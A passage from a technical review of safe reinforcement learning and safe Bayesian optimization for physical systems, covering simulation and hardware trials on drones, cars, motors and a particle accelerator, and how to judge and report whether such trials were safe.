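The researchers tested SageDynX in simulation on a pendulum, a drone that had to trace a heart shape in a plane, and a car on an oval track. For the drone and the car, they compared it with a controller that didn't learn and with one that explored before following the path, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. They measured each controller's accumulated distance from a controller that knew the true dynamics. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX's distance was about a tenth of the others', and the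 researchers observed no violations with the drone or the car. Calculating an action for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor, which is fast enough for a real vehicle because there were 60 milliseconds between actions.

The experiments were less strict than the proof. SageDynX can't check infinitely many plausible models, so for the drone and the car it checked each plan on 15 random ones. The theory requires an extra margin to make up for the unchecked models, but the researchers left it out and settled on how many models to check by what seemed to work. If a plan would break a limit under a tenth of the plausible models, a check on 15 random ones would miss this 21% of the time. The algorithm also picks the plan that looks best on those 15 models, which makes a missed violation more likely.

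The starting data were also generous, with measurements from a grid covering the full permitted range of the drone's positions, speeds, angles and thrusts. Collecting these data on a real drone would require flying at those extremes before the algorithm had a model for keeping such flights safe.

### How far the model can be trusted

The on-the-fly method, ActSafe and SageDynX all need a bound on the RKHS norm, as SafeOpt does. Modelling the dynamics makes this requirement somewhat easier to meet, because the change in state over a single step is usually smooth, even for an unstable system. The total cost of a trial, by contrast, can jump when a small change in a parameter makes the policy unstable. Engineers can also use physics to estimate roughly how much a motor can accelerate an arm in 10 milliseconds.

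Small prediction errors accumulate over a plan. In the one-gain system without corrections, an error of 0.01 at each step grows to about 0.26 after ten steps, because the system multiplies the accumulated error by 1.2 at each step. The ranges a pessimistic planner must allow for grow in the same way, so it must keep its plans short or keep the machine near states it has already measured. Contact is even harder to plan for, because a gripper's motion changes abruptly when it touches something.

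As and colleagues tested ActSafe with a model from the wrong system by training it for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then changing the motor or the floor friction. It adapted to the new environment safely with pessimism and the barrier, but sometimes broke the limit without them. Pessimism protected the robot because the uncertainty covered the difference between the two environments. An engineer can't take that for granted when a real machine differs from its simulator in ways nobody has modelled.

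### Lost performance

A filter that often overrides the policy can also interfere with learning. As and colleagues warn that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, since the machine may never carry out the actions the learner selects. Oh (2025) proves in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this problem is avoidable in principle. If the filter is permissive enough, a learner that treats it as part of the machine can achieve the same long-run reward as the best safe policy. On simulated benchmark tasks, training with such a filter caused no violations, and final performance was as good as or better than without a filter.

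The two positions are compatible, because the theorem depends on what the filter permits. In the one-gain example, an accurate filter permits states up to 1, while a filter with a margin for errors of 0.05 permits states only up to 0.75. If the best policy has to pass through 0.9, training with the stricter filter will not find it. Engineers can recover some of the lost performance by improving the model and then relaxing the filter.

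Reward and safety also depend on whether the policy learns with the filter in place. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter and a policy together. When the policy's training left out the filter's corrections, the policy kept proposing unsafe actions, rewards fell, and safety was slightly worse. The filter also needs data from its own backup policy. In one test, the share of safe behaviour averaged 97.7% without this data, compared with 100% for a fixed filter from the full method.

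Even with a filter, some early trials can be of little use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a vehicle that learns to follow a path while drifting. Early in training, the filter heavily corrected the policy, but the vehicle still strayed so far from the path that episodes ended prematurely. Later, the policy proposed safer actions and the filter intervened less. Overall, training with the filter was faster and earned higher rewards than training without it.

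### Safe behaviour that the machine can't reach safely

As with SafeOpt, good policies may be unreachable if unsafe ones separate them from the starting policies. Prajapat and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to policies connected to the starting ones through other safe policies, and ActSafe's guarantee has a similar restriction.

A learned model can sometimes cross such a gap. Suppose a robot has to get over a ditch. It can safely stop at the edge or take a running jump at 3 metres per second or more, but at any speed in between it falls in. The robot could practise sprinting and braking on flat ground, and perhaps hopping on the spot. If these data determine the length of a jump accurately enough, every plausible model will predict a safe landing at 3 metres per second, and the robot can make its first real jump at that speed. The theorems don't guarantee this, because it depends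 on whether the safe data happen to cover the physics of the jump.

SageDynX would also require that the robot can get back. If the far bank is lower and the robot can't return, the plan fails the check even when the landing is certain to be safe. The engineer can fix this by adding the far bank to the safe set, if someone has already established that the robot can stand there.

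## Judging whether the trials were safe

After a series of trials, someone has to judge from the records whether it was safe. The safety proofs can't show this, because most of them depend on numbers that nobody knew for the machine being tested.

Published hardware studies are less helpful here than their number suggests. Of the 110 that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 28 covered locomotion, 26 laboratory machines such as pendulums and quadrotors, 17 robot manipulation, and 17 medical devices. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, and only 16 used safe exploration. According to the review's tables, none of the medical studies used it, although many tuned exoskeletons and prostheses while people were wearing them. Those researchers may have protected the wearers in other ways.

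The count of 16 is slightly too low, because the tables leave out a study of a car's steering that the review mentions in its text. The tables also don't record how many trials broke a limit, so a reader has to look that up in each paper.

### Records from real machines

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran the first trials of this kind on a robot, the quadrotor, and defined its safety by performance alone. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra with a version of LoSBO that handles several constraints (*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned an electric motor drive with SafeCtrlBO, which, like StageOpt, expands the safe set before optimizing (*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*).

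The largest machine was a proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, with a beam power of 1.3 megawatts. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) adjusted the magnets that focus the beam, searching along one line through the parameter space at a time. One version of their algorithm chose each line using an estimate of the direction of improvement, and another changed one magnet at a time.

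| System | Parameters | Constraints | Trials | Improvement | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 2 | performance threshold | 30 | slow response became fast and smooth | 0 |
| Car, first run | 1 | distance from path, turning rate | 15 | 70% | 0 |
| Car, second run | 3 | distance from path, turning rate | 13 | 28% | 0 |
| Motor, SafeCtrlBO | 6 | steady-state error, control signal, performance threshold | 5 runs of 100 | overshoot fell from 11.8 to 1.0 rad/s in the best run | 39 |
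| Accelerator at full current, estimated direction | 16 | 224 signals | 2 complete runs | lower beam losses | no beam shutdown |
| Accelerator at full current, one magnet at a time | 16 | 224 signals | stopped after 110 | run cut short | 1 beam shutdown |

Each trial was one lap of a closed track, driven at about 55 km/h on the straights. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On one straight, the software added a false sideways offset of 1 metre to the car's position, and the car had to correct for it without turning faster than 0.2 radians per second.

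The algorithm needed bounds on how quickly each safety margin could change with the parameters. Menn and colleagues chose these bounds using expert knowledge and simulation. In the first run, the bound for the distance from the path was 4, so moving the parameter by a quarter of its range could change the largest error by at most 1 metre. The bound for the turning rate was 1.5, half the value in their simulation study. If 1.5 was too low, the algorithm could have accepted unsafe settings as safe, and 28 laps without a violation are not enough to rule this out.

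A communication fault also sent false readings to the algorithm during the tests, and the team recovered the correct values from the logs only afterwards. The guarantee requires every measurement error to stay below a known bound, and the errors in these readings may have exceeded it. The fault caused no violation, and Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to it, but a false reading that overstated the margin by enough could have led the algorithm to treat a dangerous setting as safe.

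### What counts as a violation

The motor's 39 violations were 7.8% of its 500 trials, if each occurred in a separate trial. Most concerned the performance threshold, which Wang and colleagues treat as a soft limit because a motor that settles slowly or overshoots isn't necessarily in danger. The rest must have concerned the steady-state error or the control signal, whose limit protects the motor from excessive current. The paper gives no figures for each constraint, and its conclusion that the method violated no current, voltage or stability limits is hard to reconcile with its statement that most, rather than all, of the violations concerned performance.

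Wang and colleagues aimed for a probability of at most 5% that any trial in a series would break a safety constraint. Without separate counts, nobody can compare the results with that target.

Among the competing methods, a version of SafeOpt also had 39 violations, and a version of StageOpt had 61. Three line-search methods had only 1, 4 and 5, but these counts don't show that line search was safer. Those methods couldn't enforce the other two limits, so the researchers counted only their violations of the performance threshold.

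Many signals on the accelerator have a warning limit and a second limit beyond it at which the protection system shuts off the beam. Kirschner and colleagues used the warning limit as the constraint wherever there was one, so a small violation didn't necessarily interrupt the beam. When the protection system did shut off the beam, it acted before the instruments had registered the measurement. The records therefore give the size of the mild violations but not of the most serious ones, so an average of the recorded sizes would be too low.

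A system can also violate its limits between trials. The accelerator's feedback systems need time to adjust after a change of settings, and may not be able to follow an abrupt one. Kirschner and colleagues therefore limited each step to 10% of the permitted range. Without this limit, tuning took about 1.5 times as long because the machine needed longer to settle. The car's controller also changed while the car was moving, because it didn't stop between laps. A record that starts only once the system has settled would miss any violation during the change.

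Researchers can explain a violation that had an outside cause, but they should still include it in the total. In *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025), the proposed method broke its constraint once during trials on a small race car. The researchers suggest that an external factor, such as noise in the estimate of the car's motion, may have been responsible. They may be right, but the same noise will be present when the car drives normally.

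### Violations caused by wrong assumptions

Tuning only one parameter doesn't guarantee safe trials. The algorithm in the 2019 race-car trials adjusted a single parameter, yet Stenger and colleagues report that wrongly set parameters of its Gaussian process model led to safety violations.

The accelerator's beam shutdown may have had a similar cause. For the tests at full current, Kirschner and colleagues combined the 224 signals into one constraint by using whichever signal was closest to its limit. That signal can change from one setting to the next, which puts kinks in the combined constraint that a smooth model represents badly. They also used no extra safety margin and set β to 1, so even with a correct model, a setting at the edge of the predicted safe set would have had about a 16% chance of lying beyond the limit. They also mention noise in a signal close to its limit as a possible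 cause.

In another experiment, they modelled the constraints separately and kept the signals 10% below their limits. The safe versions of the algorithm caused no beam shutdown. But this experiment used five magnets and about a twentieth of the production current, which left much more room below the limits. The result doesn't show that the more cautious settings would have prevented the shutdown at full current.

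### Whether the trials could have gone wrong

Trials without violations are weak evidence that a safety method works if none of the settings it could have tried were dangerous. Kirschner and colleagues also tuned an X-ray laser, SwissFEL, using 16 sensors to monitor beam losses. They observed no losses during the optimization, so the constraint never had to exclude any settings. The test mainly shows that the method can improve the beam.

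The proton accelerator at low current was a better test. Two methods without safety constraints shut off the beam at steps 12 and 19, so the search could reach dangerous settings. The safe versions started from the same poor settings and avoided the dangerous ones.

Simulations can also fail to show which method is safer. Menn and colleagues ran 100 simulated searches for each version of their experiment, and neither their method nor SafeOpt broke a limit, so they could compare the methods' performance but not their safety. One setting in the simulations followed the corners closely but made the car oscillate on the straight. It would have looked excellent on a test lap with only corners.

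Even a simulation with many dangerous settings may not predict what happens on hardware. Wang and colleagues tested SafeCtrlBO on three mathematical functions, running 100 searches of 150 or 200 trials on each. SafeCtrlBO never broke a limit in these 55,000 trials, while a method without safety constraints did so more than 17,000 times. On the motor, with the same setting of β = 2, SafeCtrlBO had 39 violations in 500 trials. The simulated functions had the regular noise and smoothness that the algorithm assumed, but the motor probably didn't.

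Safety also depends on the conditions of the trials. In their later quadrotor experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues had the drone fly a circle with a radius of 1 metre. At 1 metre per second, it could safely use aggressive settings. At higher speeds the same settings became unsafe because the drone lagged too far behind its target. The algorithm found gentler settings that worked at up to 1.8 metres per second. Even if every trial at 1 metre per second had been safe, those trials couldn't have shown whether the aggressive settings were safe at 1.8.

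### What zero violations prove

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
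|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A machine that breaks a limit in 7.2% of trials would still complete 40 trials without a violation one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 40 trials can't establish that. The car's first run had 15 trials and the quadrotor's had 30, so even under these favourable assumptions they exclude only rates above 18% and 9.5%, respectively. Excluding rates above 1% takes about 300 trials without a violation, far more than most hardware studies can run. The spinal-cord study with StageOpt had 564 trials, but a physical therapy session has little in common with a motor test.

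One violation in 40 trials raises the upper limit from 7.2% to 11.3%, so excluding a violation because it seems to have an outside cause makes a noticeable difference.

The calculation also depends on what someone wants to predict. An engineer who plans to use the same algorithm on other machines needs to know how often a whole tuning run contains a violation, so each run counts as one observation. After five runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 45% of runs. After the two accelerator runs, which also had no violations, it could be as high as 78%, however many trials each run contained.

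### Why adaptive trials are harder to judge

The formula assumes that every trial has the same risk, but a tuning algorithm changes the policy after each trial. It often tests settings close to the initial policy first and moves towards the limit later. A record with no violations therefore bounds, at best, the average risk of the policies tested, and the final policy may be much riskier than that average.

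For example, suppose 30 cautious trials each have a 0.1% chance of a violation, and ten trials near the limit each have a 10% chance. The average risk is 2.6% per trial, and there is a 34% chance that all 40 trials are free of violations. In that case, someone who applied the formula to the final policy would conclude that it breaks the limit at most 7.2% of the time, but the true figure is 10%.

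Trials within a run also depend on one another. If a lucky reading makes a safety margin look larger than it is, the algorithm may treat several dangerous settings as safe at once. All the trials in a run rely on the same assumptions about smoothness and noise, so 100 trials in one run test those assumptions much less thoroughly than ten trials in each of ten runs on different machines.

An algorithm can improve its safety record without learning anything. If it repeated a very cautious starting policy 300 times, it would probably have no violations, and the upper limit on its violation rate would be 1%. But that limit would apply only to the starting policy.

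To judge the final policy, the engineer should stop the search and run that policy repeatedly without changing it. The engineer should choose the number of runs beforehand, and the runs should cover the conditions the policy will meet in use. The formula then applies reasonably well, provided that heat or wear doesn't build up from one run to the next. Trials from the search shouldn't count among these runs, because they tested other policies or helped to select this one.

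The measured margins contain more information than the number of violations. Suppose two policies each complete 40 repeats without a violation. The first has an average margin of 0.5 metres and the second 0.2 metres, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the first policy will almost never break the limit, but the second will break it in about 2.3% of trials. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the assumed distribution, which may not account for rare events such as a gust of wind or a failed sensor.

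### What a report should state

Stenger and colleagues provide a checklist for comparing tuning methods. It includes the search range, the number of trials, the model's settings, the competing methods and a check of the recorded motion. They wrote it for problems without safety constraints, and add only that the number of violations can be informative when such constraints exist. To judge safety, a reader needs more:

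- every trial, including aborted trials and abandoned runs, with the reason for each stop
- the number, size and duration of the violations for each constraint, and any readings that a shutdown cut off
- the starting policy, its safety margin and the number of times the machine repeated it
- the assumptions that the team fixed before the first trial, such as β, the length scales, the bounds on slope and noise, and the search range
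- any intervention by an operator, such as a manual stop, a restart or a change to the search range
- any change in conditions, such as speed, load, temperature, battery charge or a faulty sensor

Aborted trials matter because someone usually stops a trial when it looks dangerous. Suppose an operator stops five of 45 trials just before they reach a limit, and the report describes only the other 40. Readers would see only safe trials and wouldn't know that the algorithm had chosen five policies that required the operator to step in. Berkenkamp and colleagues reported the quadrotor run that they abandoned after a crash. If they had left it out, readers might have concluded that a performance threshold was enough to keep a drone safe.

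The duration of a violation shows whether it could have done damage. A motor may tolerate twice its rated current for a tenth of a second but overheat after a minute. If the report gives only the highest current, readers can't tell these two cases apart.

Anyone who reports a probability of safety, such as 95%, also needs to specify whether it applies to each trial or to the whole series, because the two risks can be very different. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that a constant β roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole series.

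Kirschner and colleagues report ten tuned parameters for SwissFEL in their text but 24 in a figure caption. The discrepancy doesn't affect safety directly, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which number is right.

### Warning signs

A change to the model's parameters after a near miss deserves close attention. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed these parameters before the trials, because re-estimating them from data the algorithm chose itself may produce bounds that no longer contain the true function. Menn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which re-estimating the parameters during a SafeOpt search led to violations.

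Shortening the length scales after a near miss is sensible because it makes the search more cautious. But the trials before and after the change tested different versions of the algorithm, so the report should count them separately. Lengthening the scales is more worrying, since the algorithm may soon return to the same region with less caution. LoSBO's safety check doesn't use length scales, so the equivalent warning sign there is a change to the slope or noise bound.

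A safe set can stop growing for several reasons. If the measured margins at its edge are close to zero, the search has probably reached the real limit. If they are still large, the assumptions may be too cautious. Kirschner and colleagues found that assuming very short length scales slows the expansion. In such cases, a record without violations comes mostly from settings near the starting policy. A reader should also check whether the team relaxed the assumptions to restart the search, because the later trials would then carry more risk than the earlier ones.

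The safe set can also shrink when a setting the model predicted to be safe turns out to be unsafe. If the algorithm can take only small steps, it may then have no safe setting within reach. Kirschner and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier safe setting and continuing with a shorter length scale. The report should mention any such restart, because it shows that the model's predictions had failed.

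Readers can find less obvious errors by comparing each measured margin with the range the model predicted before the trial. With β = 2 and measurement noise included, about one reading in 20 should fall outside that range. If eight of 40 do, the ranges are too narrow, even if no trial has broken a limit. At the accelerator, the researchers plotted predictions and measurements during the search to notice such errors early. Readers can check for them afterwards only if the report includes the original predictions, because a model already fitted to the results will usually appear to agree with them.
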